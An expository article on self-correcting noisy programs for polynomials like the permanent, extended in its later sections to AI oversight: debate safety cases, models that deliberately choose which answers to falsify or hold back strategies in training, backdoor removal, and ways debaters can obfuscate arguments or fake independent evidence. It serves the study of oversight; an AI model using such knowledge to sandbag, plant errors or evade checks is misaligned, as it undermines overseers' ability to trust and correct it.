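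A candidate for the permanent of 10 by 10 matrices can also be applied to smaller matrices. The user places the smaller matrix in one corner of a 10 by 10 matrix, with ones on the rest of the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The larger matrix then has the same permanent as the smaller one.

1. For a random field element, check that the candidate returns the element itself as the permanent of the 1 by 1 matrix.
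2. For each size from 2 to 10, draw a random matrix and check that the candidate's value for it equals the combination of its values for the minors.

The permanent passes every time. If the candidate is a different polynomial of degree at most 10, at least one of the ten equations must fail for some inputs, because together they determine the value at every matrix, from size 1 upwards. The difference between the two sides of that equation is a non-zero polynomial of degree at most 11, so the false candidate passes with probability at most 11/10,007, or 0.11%.

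For example, the permanent plus 1 fails at size 1, where it returns x + 1 for the entry x. The determinant passes at size 1 but usually fails at size 2, where the two sides are ad − bc and ad + bc.

The whole test evaluates each candidate 64 times. Each evaluation requires many runs of the noisy program, but the user has to perform the test only once per matrix size. A uniform algorithm can carry out the test without advice. Combining the test with the anchor method turns a noisy solver with enough agreement at every size into a randomised algorithm for all matrices.

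In 1998, Impagliazzo and Wigderson used the permanent's structure for a related purpose, to remove advice from a result on pseudorandom generators. Given circuits that compute the permanent for one matrix size, an algorithm can use row expansion to find circuits for the next size. According to Impagliazzo, the outcome is that either every problem solvable in exponential time has an efficient randomised algorithm, or every problem with an efficient randomised algorithm has a deterministic one that runs in less than exponential time and works on almost all instances.

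### A chain of smaller permanents

Jin-Yi Cai, Aduri Pavan and D. Sivakumar (1999) obtained a uniform algorithm differently, by combining Sudan's list decoder with a technique from interactive proofs that replaces claims about several values of a polynomial with a claim about one value. Using the curve corrector's random coefficients, the method finds the permanent of a 10 by 10 matrix M as follows.

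1. Let I(t) be the curve of degree 9 through the ten minors of M, with the j-th minor at t = j. Draw two random 9 by 9 matrices A and B, and define C(t) = I(t) + (t − 1)(t − 2)…(t − 10)(A + tB).
2. Run the program for 9 by 9 matrices on C(t) for all values of t other than 1, …, 10.
3. List-decode the results. The permanent of C(t) is a polynomial in t of degree at most 99, because each entry of C(t) has degree at most 11.
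4. Pick a value t₀ at which all candidates differ, and find the permanent of C(t₀) by the same method, using the program for 8 by 8 matrices. Keep the candidate that has this value at t₀.
5. Evaluate that candidate at t = 1, …, 10 to get the permanents of the ten minors, and combine them into the permanent of M.

The permanent of C(t₀) serves as the trusted value. It requires another trusted value for a matrix one size smaller, and so on, until the matrix is small enough to compute its permanent directly. This chain contains only one matrix of each size, whereas plain expansion would lead to ten matrices of size 9, ninety of size 8 and eventually millions.

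Suppose the program is right on 30% of matrices of each size over the field of size 10,007. Among the 9,997 points of the first curve, about 2,999 values are right. The points are pairwise independent, so by Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that fewer than 2,500 are right is at most 0.84%. With a cut-off of 2,500 matches, the list has at most four candidates. These can coincide at no more than 594 values of t, so a suitable t₀ is easy to find. If the chain stops at a 2 by 2 matrix, it needs eight lists. The total failure probability is then below 7%, and the method runs the program about 80,000 times.

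The list decoder needs about 14% agreement here, or 10% with Guruswami and Sudan's later algorithm. For n by n matrices, the polynomial along the curve has degree n² − 1, so the required agreement is on the order of n/√q. Over the field of size 101, the method cannot work for n = 10, since 91 values cannot determine a polynomial of degree 99.

### How few right answers are enough

Cai, Pavan and Sivakumar proved that an efficient algorithm that computes the permanent correctly for any inverse polynomial fraction of matrices, such as 1/n⁵, would give an efficient randomised algorithm for all matrices. The field must be polynomially larger than the inverse of that fraction. Every problem in #P would then have an efficient randomised algorithm, so P^#P would equal BPP. A method that treats the original algorithm as a black box can hardly work with less than an inverse polynomial fraction of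 correct answers, because it may run the algorithm polynomially many times without getting one.

Uriel Feige and Carsten Lund had reached much smaller fractions in 1992, before an efficient list decoder existed. They showed that if an efficient algorithm computes the permanent modulo p on at least a fraction 49n³/√p of all n by n matrices, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of classes of problems, starting with P and NP, each containing the one before. Most researchers believe all its levels are different. For n = 10, the fraction is below 1 only for primes above 2.4 billion. But p can be exponentially large in n, which makes the fraction exponentially small.

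Feige and Lund also relied on interactive proofs. An untrusted prover with unlimited computing power can supply polynomials that nobody could find efficiently at the time, and the verifier can reject false ones by using the permanent's expansion into smaller permanents. Their conclusion differs because this method gives an efficient way to check a permanent but not to compute it. Ghasemi, Gross and Kopparty (2025), in *Permanental Rank versus Determinantal Rank of Random Matrices over Finite Fields*, note that Feige and Lund's hardness result needs a stronger assumption than the others. If P^#P equals BPP, the polynomial hierarchy collapses, but the reverse may not hold.

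We could compute the permanent even with a program that returned several values for each matrix, as long as one of them was always right. Ghasemi and colleagues credit this list version to Cai and Lane Hemachandra, who proved it in 1991.

All of these results fix the prime and vary the matrix. In *Chinese Remaindering with Errors*, Goldreich, Ron and Sudan (1998) let both vary. The program receives a random n-bit prime and a random matrix, and may fail completely for most primes. An integer is determined by its remainders modulo enough primes, so the remainders form a kind of error-correcting code. For instance, the permanent of a 10 by 10 matrix of zeros and ones is at most 3,628,800, so its remainders modulo 101, 103, 107 and 109 determine it. With the first ten primes above 100, their simpler decoder can correct two wrong remainders. Their list decoder can handle many more errors when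 there are enough primes. They conclude that P^#P = BPP follows if the program is right with inverse polynomial probability over the choice of both prime and matrix.

According to Ghasemi and colleagues, nobody knows whether computing the permanent of 99% of matrices modulo a small fixed prime is as hard as computing it for all of them. Over the field with three elements, a program that always returns zero may be right about a third of the time. In Daniel Scheinerman's computations with random 30 by 30 matrices, the share with permanent zero was very close to one third. The best proven upper bound on this share for large matrices is about 44%, which is the share with determinant zero.

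### Competing defenders

If two parties claim different values for the permanent of the same matrix, a referee who cannot compute the permanent can still identify one who is wrong.

1. Each defender states the permanents of all minors along the first row.
2. The referee checks that each defender's values add up to the claimed permanent. A defender whose values do not add up loses.
3. If both sets of values add up, they must differ for at least one minor. The defenders repeat the procedure for the first such minor.
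4. When the disputed matrix has size 2, the referee computes its permanent and rejects any defender who gave a different value.

Take the matrix with rows (1, 2, 1), (0, 1, 3) and (2, 1, 1). An honest defender claims that its permanent is 18 and gives 4, 6 and 2 for the minors, which is consistent because 1·4 + 2·6 + 1·2 = 18. A dishonest defender claims 12 and gives 4, 3 and 2, which is also consistent because 1·4 + 2·3 + 1·2 = 12. They first disagree on the second minor, which has rows (0, 3) and (2, 1). Its permanent is 0·1 + 3·2 = 6, so the referee rejects the claim of 12.

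For a 10 by 10 matrix, each defender states at most 52 permanents of minors, and the referee needs about as many multiplications. An honest defender never loses, so if the list gives L different values, at most L − 1 contests eliminate all but the right one. The candidates can serve as their own defenders, because each can compute the permanents of smaller matrices using the padding described earlier. This works even if some candidates do not compute polynomials, but it finds the right value for only one input at a time.

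Computations without such an expansion can be refereed step by step. *Practical Delegation of Computation Using Multiple Servers*, by Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum (2011), gives a protocol for refereed delegation, in which a user hands the same computation to several servers. If two servers return different results, they send the user hashes (short fingerprints) of the computer's state at intermediate steps. The servers agree on the initial state and disagree on the final one, so the user can find the first disagreement by binary search. For a trillion steps, this takes about 40 rounds. The user then carries out the disputed step, checking the small part of memory that step needs against the last agreed hash.

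The protocol guarantees the right result if at least one server is honest and no server can find two states with the same hash. The honest server has to carry out the whole computation. The referee needs little computing power, and the computation can be any program, not only a low-degree polynomial.

The servers must agree on which computation they are supposed to perform. Suppose one candidate program computes the permanent and another the determinant. If each defender only had to show that it ran its own program correctly, both would succeed. Row expansion avoids this problem because only the permanent satisfies it. There is also no dispute to settle if two servers run copies of the same faulty software, because they return the same wrong result. AI debate uses competing defenders with a person as the referee. The next section covers it, along with protocols for a single prover.

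### Lists in statistics

Statisticians face a similar choice when most of their data may be false. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Moses Charikar, Jacob Steinhardt and Gregory Valiant (2017) studied data sets in which only a fraction α of the points comes from the distribution of interest and an adversary may choose the rest. If α is one third, the adversary can add two groups of points that differ from the real one only in their means, so no method can tell from the data which mean is right.

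Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant therefore asked for a short list of answers, one of which is accurate, and called this list-decodable learning. They gave an efficient algorithm for estimating means that returns a list of length on the order of 1/α, provided the real data have bounded variance in every direction. They also introduced a semi-verified model, in which the user has a small set of data points known to come from the right distribution. The algorithm uses the large untrusted set to produce the list and the small set to choose an entry from it.

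The verified set can be small even if the data have thousands of dimensions. To compare two candidate means, the user projects the verified points onto the line between them and checks which candidate their average is closer to. Suppose the candidates are 10 standard deviations apart and one of them is exactly right. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of k verified points is closer to the wrong one with probability at most 1/(25k). With ten verified points, the user therefore picks the true mean over nine false ones with probability at least 96%.

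Candidates that are not polynomials can be so close together that a small sample cannot distinguish them. The user may then pick the wrong one, but the resulting error is small.

Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and Alistair Stewart (2018) later reduced the error for normally distributed data, and Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri, Sidhanth Mohanty and Morris Yau (2020) estimated means in nearly linear time. Sushrut Karmalkar, Adam Klivans and Pravesh Kothari (2019), and independently Prasad Raghavendra and Yau, extended the approach to linear regression, where a fraction α of the data follows one unknown linear function. These regression algorithms take time polynomial in the dimension, but the exponent grows as α shrinks, and a 2021 lower bound suggests that this is unavoidable for a broad class of methods. The exponent does not grow this way for the linear-function algorithm of Goldreich and colleagues,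 which can choose its own inputs.

### Cost, trust and failure

The table compares the sources of outside information. The figures are for 10 by 10 matrices over the field of size 10,007 and a list of three candidates.

| Source | Cost | What the user has to trust | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted value | One permanent, computed once | The source of the value | A wrong value matches a false candidate |
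| Advice | Two bits per matrix size | Whoever supplies the bits | Wrong bits select a false candidate |
| Row expansion | 64 evaluations per candidate, once | Only the identity itself | A false polynomial passes, with probability at most 0.11% |
| Competing defenders | Up to 52 values per defender for each disputed matrix | That at least one defender is right | All defenders are wrong |
| Verified sample (in statistics) | A few data points | That they come from the right distribution | Candidates are too close together to separate |

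For the permanent, row expansion requires the least trust, but few functions have such an identity. A user who knows only that a function is a polynomial of degree 10 needs a trusted value or an honest defender.

The sources also differ when the list does not contain the true polynomial, for example because the program's agreement is lower than the user assumed. The chance that any of three false candidates matches a random trusted value is then at most 0.3%, so the user almost always notices. All three are also likely to fail the row expansion test. Advice gives no warning, since two bits always point to some entry. In a contest between two false defenders, the referee may reject only one, and the other's value then stands.

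## Treating an AI model as the faulty solver

An AI model that answers hard questions is much like a faulty program for a polynomial, but it may give some of its wrong answers on purpose. Researchers call the problem of supervising such a model scalable oversight, and some of their proposals aim to bound the model's error rate.

### Why a low error rate may not be enough

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for a model that does AI research inside the company that built it. They consider the danger that the model sabotages this research, for example by producing false results. The company trains the model by debate, in which two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a person judges the exchange, and the verdict determines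 the systems' rewards. The safety case has four claims.

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which neither can gain much by changing its strategy.
2. In such an equilibrium, the model makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit ε.
4. At an error rate of ε, the model cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

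The fourth claim requires a setting in which a few bad actions do little damage. In the sketch, one copy of the model answers developers' questions but cannot run code. Another works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind yet. For example, nobody knows how to rule out that a model holds back its best strategies during training so that training does not reinforce them.

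In its alignment agenda, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a weakness of error rates. Learning theory usually guarantees a success rate of 1 − ε and treats the failures as randomly distributed over the questions. A sufficiently advanced model might control which questions it gets wrong. At an error rate of 1%, a model gets about 100 of 10,000 questions wrong, and these could be the 100 that matter most.

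Self-correctors handle this kind of adversary because their guarantee holds wherever the errors fall. A self-corrector applied to an AI model would replace an average accuracy over many questions with a guarantee for each one.

### What the guarantee requires

The questions would need polynomial structure, meaning that the user can write each question as a point in a vector space over a finite field and that the right answers follow a polynomial of known low degree. Permanents, matrix products and some other calculations meet this condition, but most of the questions in the safety case do not.

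The error rate must also refer to the distribution from which the corrector draws its queries. For the correctors over large fields, this is the uniform distribution over all inputs. A model may answer 99% of its users' questions correctly and still fail on most random matrices, which users rarely ask about. To measure the relevant rate, the user must check the model's answers against known correct answers on a uniformly random sample of inputs. If the model answers 300 such questions without a mistake, the user can conclude with about 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%.

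Uniform queries help when a model might behave well only during tests, because each of the corrector's queries, taken alone, has the same distribution as a random test question. A model that sees only one question at a time therefore seems unable to treat the corrector's queries and test questions differently, unless something else reveals which is which, such as the date or the number of questions arriving at once.

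Finally, the model must answer as one fixed function. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, which is harmless here, but a model that remembered earlier queries could work out the user's question. The user would therefore have to put each query in a fresh session with no shared files. Copies that can exchange messages would count as one model with a memory.

### Dishonesty rates of 1%, 30% and 60%

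Suppose a model meets these conditions and the true function is a polynomial of degree 10, such as the 10 by 10 permanent. The results for the three rates are inferred from the thresholds for polynomials, not measured on AI models. They assume at first that every wrong answer is a lie.

At a 1% error rate, interpolation on a random line is enough. Each attempt takes eleven queries and is right with probability at least 89%. A majority vote over 31 attempts, or 341 queries, brings the error probability for any single question below one in a million. This holds over the fields of size 101 and 10,007. With a vote, interpolation can handle this error rate for polynomials of degree up to 48.

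At a 30% error rate, adversarially placed errors can make decoding along a line fail, but the curve corrector still works. With 100 points per curve over the field of size 101, each attempt fails with probability at most 21%. A vote among 69 curves, which takes 6,900 queries, again brings the error probability below one in a million.

A model that answers 60% of inputs wrongly is past the unique-decoding barrier. If its wrong answers are unrelated to one another, the corrector reports failure. If they all match a single other low-degree polynomial, the corrector returns that polynomial's value on every question, including those the model answered correctly. List decoding can still help over the field of size 10,007, because at most two polynomials of degree 10 agree with the model on 40% or more of inputs. The user then needs outside information, such as one trusted value, to choose between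 them.

The limits are much lower for inputs of zeros and ones. An error rate of 1% is below the limit only up to degree 5, and a rate of 30% is above it even for linear functions.

Honest mistakes and lies both count toward the corrector's error limit. Suppose a model makes honest mistakes on 25% of inputs and lies on another 30%. The curve corrector over the field of size 10,007 could handle either share alone, but together they leave only 45% of the answers right, which is too few. With 25% honest mistakes, the guarantee holds only if the model lies on at most about another 24% of inputs.

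Honest mistakes can also be coherent. A model that computes determinants instead of permanents because it misunderstands its task gives the corrector the same values as one that does so to deceive, so the corrector cannot tell them apart. The difference may matter more in oversight. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems, states that accidental mistakes are expected to do less harm than strategic ones. One of its problems is to prove that a weaker form of stability is enough if a model only has to avoid intentional mistakes.

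### Removing backdoors without detecting them

A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets an attacker control a model's output on chosen inputs while the model performs well on average. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) give the example of a tax authority that buys a model for spotting fraudulent filings. The supplier could build in a secret list of people whose filings always pass. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir had earlier shown that some backdoors cannot be detected without breaking standard cryptography. But a user may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it.

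Their introductory example is a program P that adds and subtracts modulo n and is wrong on 15% of inputs, chosen independently at random. To add x and y, the user draws a random number u and has the program compute

(x + u) + (y − u).

This takes three runs, one for each of the two brackets and one for the final sum. All three are right about 0.85³ = 61% of the time, so a majority vote over many choices of u almost always gives the right sum.

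The errors must be randomly placed because one of the three runs always has x as its first number. If an attacker made the program fail whenever the first number is x, the error rate would rise by only about 1/n, but every attempt to add something to x would include a wrong value. A corrector for errors in the worst places would have to randomise both numbers in every run. The user could run P on x + r and y + s, then on r and s, and subtract the results, but this takes more additions than the original problem.

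In the main results, the attacker chooses the model's errors. Goldwasser and colleagues require the cleaned-up answers to be accurate and essentially the same whichever model the supplier delivered, provided that model was accurate on average. The user can check average accuracy with random labelled examples, but has to assume that the true labels, which the attacker does not control, are close to a function of a particular kind. The results cover three kinds of function, all for uniformly distributed inputs.

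**Linear labels.** The inputs are points of a bounded convex region in n-dimensional space, and the labels are real numbers close to a linear function. The two-query method for linear functions fails here because subtracting a random point u from the input x can give a point outside the region. The new method draws two random points on a line with x, each uniformly distributed over the region. It fits a straight line to the model's values at those points and evaluates it at x. It repeats this several times and takes the median of the results.

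Most of the volume of a high-dimensional region lies far from any given point. For the drawn point to be uniform, its distance r from x, as a fraction of the distance to the boundary, must have density n·rⁿ⁻¹. In 100 dimensions, half of the points lie in the last 0.7% of the segment from x to the boundary. Extending a line from two such points back to x magnifies small errors by a factor on the order of n. If the model is within δ/(20n) of the labels on most inputs, the corrected value is within δ at every input. The number of queries does not depend on n, and the method needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes on the order of n labelled examples.

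A second version loses less accuracy. It assumes that the noise in the true labels is not malicious, and it uses some labelled examples to estimate and subtract any constant bias that an attacker has built into the model. The attacker can then no longer shift the expected answer for a chosen input.

**Polynomial labels.** For degree d, the method draws d + 1 points on a line through x and interpolates, much like the first corrector over finite fields. Both the model and the labels may be far from the polynomial on at most 1/(20d) of inputs. For degree 10, this is 0.5%, compared with 3% for interpolation over a finite field. The proof must count both kinds of deviation and allow for points that lie too close together. Each attempt succeeds with probability at least 19/30, and the median of many attempts is almost certainly accurate.

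Real numbers also bring a loss of precision that finite fields do not have. On most inputs, the model's error must be smaller than the desired final error by a factor of

4(80nd²)ᵈ.

For a quadratic function of ten variables, this is about 41 million.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. For an even degree d, the polynomials 0 and (1 − x₁² − … − xₙ²)^(d/2) differ by 1 at the centre of the unit ball. But almost all of the ball's volume is near its surface, where the second polynomial is close to 0. With 100 variables and degree 4, the two differ by less than 0.01 on more than 99% of the ball. A model that always returns 0 is then nearly right for both, and nobody can infer the value at the centre from its outputs. The argument is the same as the one with P and Q, except that two real polynomials can be nearly equal on most inputs without being exactly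 equal there.

**Fourier-heavy labels.** Here the inputs are strings of n values, each 1 or −1. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of distinct input variables, and the weights are called its Fourier coefficients. A function is τ-heavy if every non-zero coefficient has absolute value at least τ. Small decision trees are an example. The method produces a complete clean model in two steps.

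1. Run the Goldreich–Levin algorithm on the suspect model to find which products have large coefficients.
2. Estimate those coefficients from fresh labelled examples, without using the model.

The result requires that the model and some τ-heavy function each fit the labels with mean squared error at most (τ/6)². Their corresponding coefficients then differ by at most τ/3. Each true coefficient therefore has size at least 2τ/3 in the model, while any product absent from the function has a coefficient of size at most τ/3. An attacker who stays within the permitted error cannot hide a product or add a false one, so the final model depends only on the fresh examples.

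For yes-or-no labels, the method allows an error rate of up to (τ/12)². Functions of degree 3 are 1/4-heavy, so τ is 1/4 and the limit is about 0.04%, far below the unique-decoding barrier of 6.25% for this degree. But the method can save a lot of computation. When the degree is the logarithm of the number of variables, cleaning a model takes polynomial time, and researchers conjecture that learning the function from random examples takes longer than that.

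None of this works for labels without structure. If the label of every input is an independent coin toss, the model's answers on other inputs contain no information about the correct label for a given input. Goldwasser and colleagues show that any method for cleaning such a model needs about as many queries and examples combined as learning from scratch needs examples. They also cite Vitaly Feldman's theorem that queries give no general advantage over random examples if a method must work for every distribution of inputs.

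As they describe it, parallel work by Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton and others reverses the roles. The attacker chooses the true function, and the defender has to answer on a random input. One open question from that work, listed by UK AISI, is whether some natural class of functions can be efficiently defended but not efficiently learned from examples. UK AISI also asks for better formal definitions of what it means to defend a model.

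### Checking a single prover

In debate, the judge relies on one AI system to expose the false claims of another. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) uses code review as an example. One debater writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a function returns a wrong value. They narrow the dispute until a person only has to check which version of a library is installed. This resembles refereeing a disputed permanent by row expansion. However, a dishonest debater can exploit the procedure by splitting an easy problem into claims that are too hard for either side to check. The opponent may then know the argument has a flaw but be unable to find it.

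In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able systems, at least one of them truthful. They ask whether a person, the verifier, could instead check a single untrusted system, the prover. Interactive proofs already allow this for ordinary computations. In AI oversight, however, the computation may depend on an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings the proof cannot describe, such as human judgement or a large database. The verifier can put questions to the oracle but wants to ask very few.

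Chen and colleagues start from an impossibility result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, which shows that no proof system of this kind can be efficient for every computation. Suppose a computation makes thousands of queries to a random oracle, and changing any one answer changes its result. The verifier then has to check every answer. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem in two special cases.

The first case is a computation whose result stays the same even if any fraction ε of the oracle's answers is wrong.

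1. The prover carries out the computation and sends a short hash that commits it to the complete list of questions and answers.
2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that the computation, with the answers on this list, leads to the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε random positions on the list, and the prover reveals the entries there.
4. The verifier puts those questions to the oracle and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

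If at most a fraction ε of the listed answers is false, the claimed result is still correct. If more are false, the check misses all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14%. For ε = 1%, the verifier asks the oracle 200 questions, however long the computation is. With 1,000 questions, the probability of missing every false answer falls below one in 20,000.

As in self-correction, the prover may choose which answers to falsify. But the oracle needs no algebraic structure, because the protection comes from the computation's tolerance of errors. This version's security assumes that the prover has limited computing power. Another version works against provers with unlimited power but needs more oracle questions when they depend on earlier answers.

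In the second case, the computation need not tolerate any errors, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to two polynomials G and F, where G(i) is the i-th question and F(i) is the prover's answer. If all the answers are right, F equals the oracle's polynomial applied to G. The verifier picks a random field element u, asks the prover for G(u) and F(u), and checks with a single oracle query that F(u) is the right answer to G(u). If any answer is wrong, F and the oracle's polynomial applied to G are different polynomials, which rarely agree at a random point. For a million questions, an oracle of degree 10 and a field with 2¹²⁸ elements, an F with a wrong answer passes with probability below 10⁻³¹. Here too, the prover must have limited computing power.

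The single query goes to a random point, and G(u) will usually not correspond to any real question. A human judge could not answer such a query, but a database extended to a polynomial over a large field can.

The one oracle answer must also be correct. An oracle with a low average error rate could still be wrong at G(u), because the prover helps determine G. It seems possible to combine this protocol with a self-corrector, which would recover the value at G(u) from several random queries. At degree 10, interpolation would require at least eleven queries instead of one. This combination is an inference, not part of the paper.

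Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks tolerate errors in the required sense and whether their protocols would be efficient in practice. They also assume that the verifier has a description of the computation and lacks only the resources to run it. No such description exists for a task that nobody knows how to specify.

### Experiments on chips and with debaters

Researchers have used self-correction to protect cryptographic hardware and measured the results. An attacker with access to a device can disturb its power supply or clock so that the processor skips or corrupts an instruction. For a common way of computing RSA signatures, a single faulty signature can reveal the secret key. In *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks*, Erata, Chiu and colleagues (2024) replaced basic operations such as modular multiplication and exponentiation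 with randomised versions. Each version computes the result from several runs on random inputs, repeats this with new random numbers, and takes a majority vote.

They tested the method on RSA signatures and on key generation for Kyber, an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. According to their abstract, the method "reduces the number of faults to 95.4% in average". Literally, this means that most of the faults remained, but the paper presents the method as effective, so the figure probably means a reduction by 95.4%. The random inputs also hid the secret values, which reduced the information leaking through the device's power consumption by two orders of magnitude.

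These experiments show that self-correction can run on real devices, but they only partly model a dishonest AI system, because an outside attacker causes the faults and the processor does not choose which questions to fail on.

The language model experiments that Buhl and colleagues review concern debate, not algebraic correction. Debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked. As of May 2025, this benefit had not carried over to settings where debaters and judges had much the same information. The results are for the judges' average accuracy, so they do not guarantee accuracy on each question.

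### Questions in natural language

The most obvious objection to using self-correction for AI oversight is that ordinary questions are not inputs to a polynomial. To find out whether a contract has a dangerous clause, a corrector would have to ask about random contracts, and the answers would together have to determine the answer for this one. There is no known way to do this for most such questions, and the result on unstructured labels shows that some structure is necessary.

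Any table of answers can be turned into a polynomial. For example, each entry in a table of a million yes-or-no answers can be numbered with 20 bits, and a polynomial of degree at most 20 in those bits has the right value at every entry. Chen and colleagues mention this standard construction as a way to make a database fit their second protocol.

The polynomial does not seem to help correct a model. It has no redundancy on the original entries, since changing any single answer gives another polynomial of degree at most 20. Redundancy appears only when the inputs range over a larger field. The value at a typical new point is a weighted sum of all million answers, so the model would have to accurately answer questions that mean nothing to a person.

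Another reply is to look for redundancy in language. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people, and taking the majority answer. This can remove accidental errors, but a deceptive model can answer every rephrasing falsely. Goldwasser and colleagues criticise randomised smoothing, a defence that averages a model's answers over inputs close to the original, for the same reason. An attacker can corrupt the answers to all inputs near a chosen one without noticeably changing the average error rate. Self-correction avoids this because each of its queries could fall anywhere in the input space.

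Brown-Cohen and colleagues look for redundancy in the evidence for a claim. In their protocol, a prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, and an estimator assigns a probability to each. The prover must then show that one of these probabilities is wrong in a particular direction. If neither side can find the flaw in an argument, the estimator wins, so the prover no longer benefits from hiding flaws. However, an honest prover can win only with a stable argument, whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities. A vote over many independent pieces of evidence can make an argument stable. In code review, these could be many separate tests, so that the conclusion does not depend on any one of them.

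The protocol does not check that the evidence is independent. If nine independent pieces of evidence are each right 80% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 2% of the time. If all nine repeat the same source, the majority is wrong 20% of the time. UK AISI warns that an AI system could offer many pieces of evidence that look independent but share an origin, and that human judges share biases that persist over time. Such errors resemble the coherent errors of a faulty program, because repetition makes the wrong answer look better supported.

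UK AISI therefore asks for threshold theorems in natural language. Threshold theorems in other fields show how to turn an unstable computation into a stable one, for example by error correction. A version for arguments would have to give the amount of redundancy an argument needs and the share of wrong steps it could then tolerate. To match a self-corrector's guarantee, it would also have to hold when a dishonest model chooses which steps are wrong.

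The same problem arises with the human judges of a debate. In a comment under UK AISI's agenda, a member of the team proposes assuming only that the judges are wrong on some unknown fraction ε of questions. The protocol would then test whether wrong judgements on a suitably chosen fraction ε could reverse the outcome, and report uncertainty if they could. Like a decoder that reports failure, the protocol would leave some questions unanswered rather than return an answer that a few well-placed errors could have produced.
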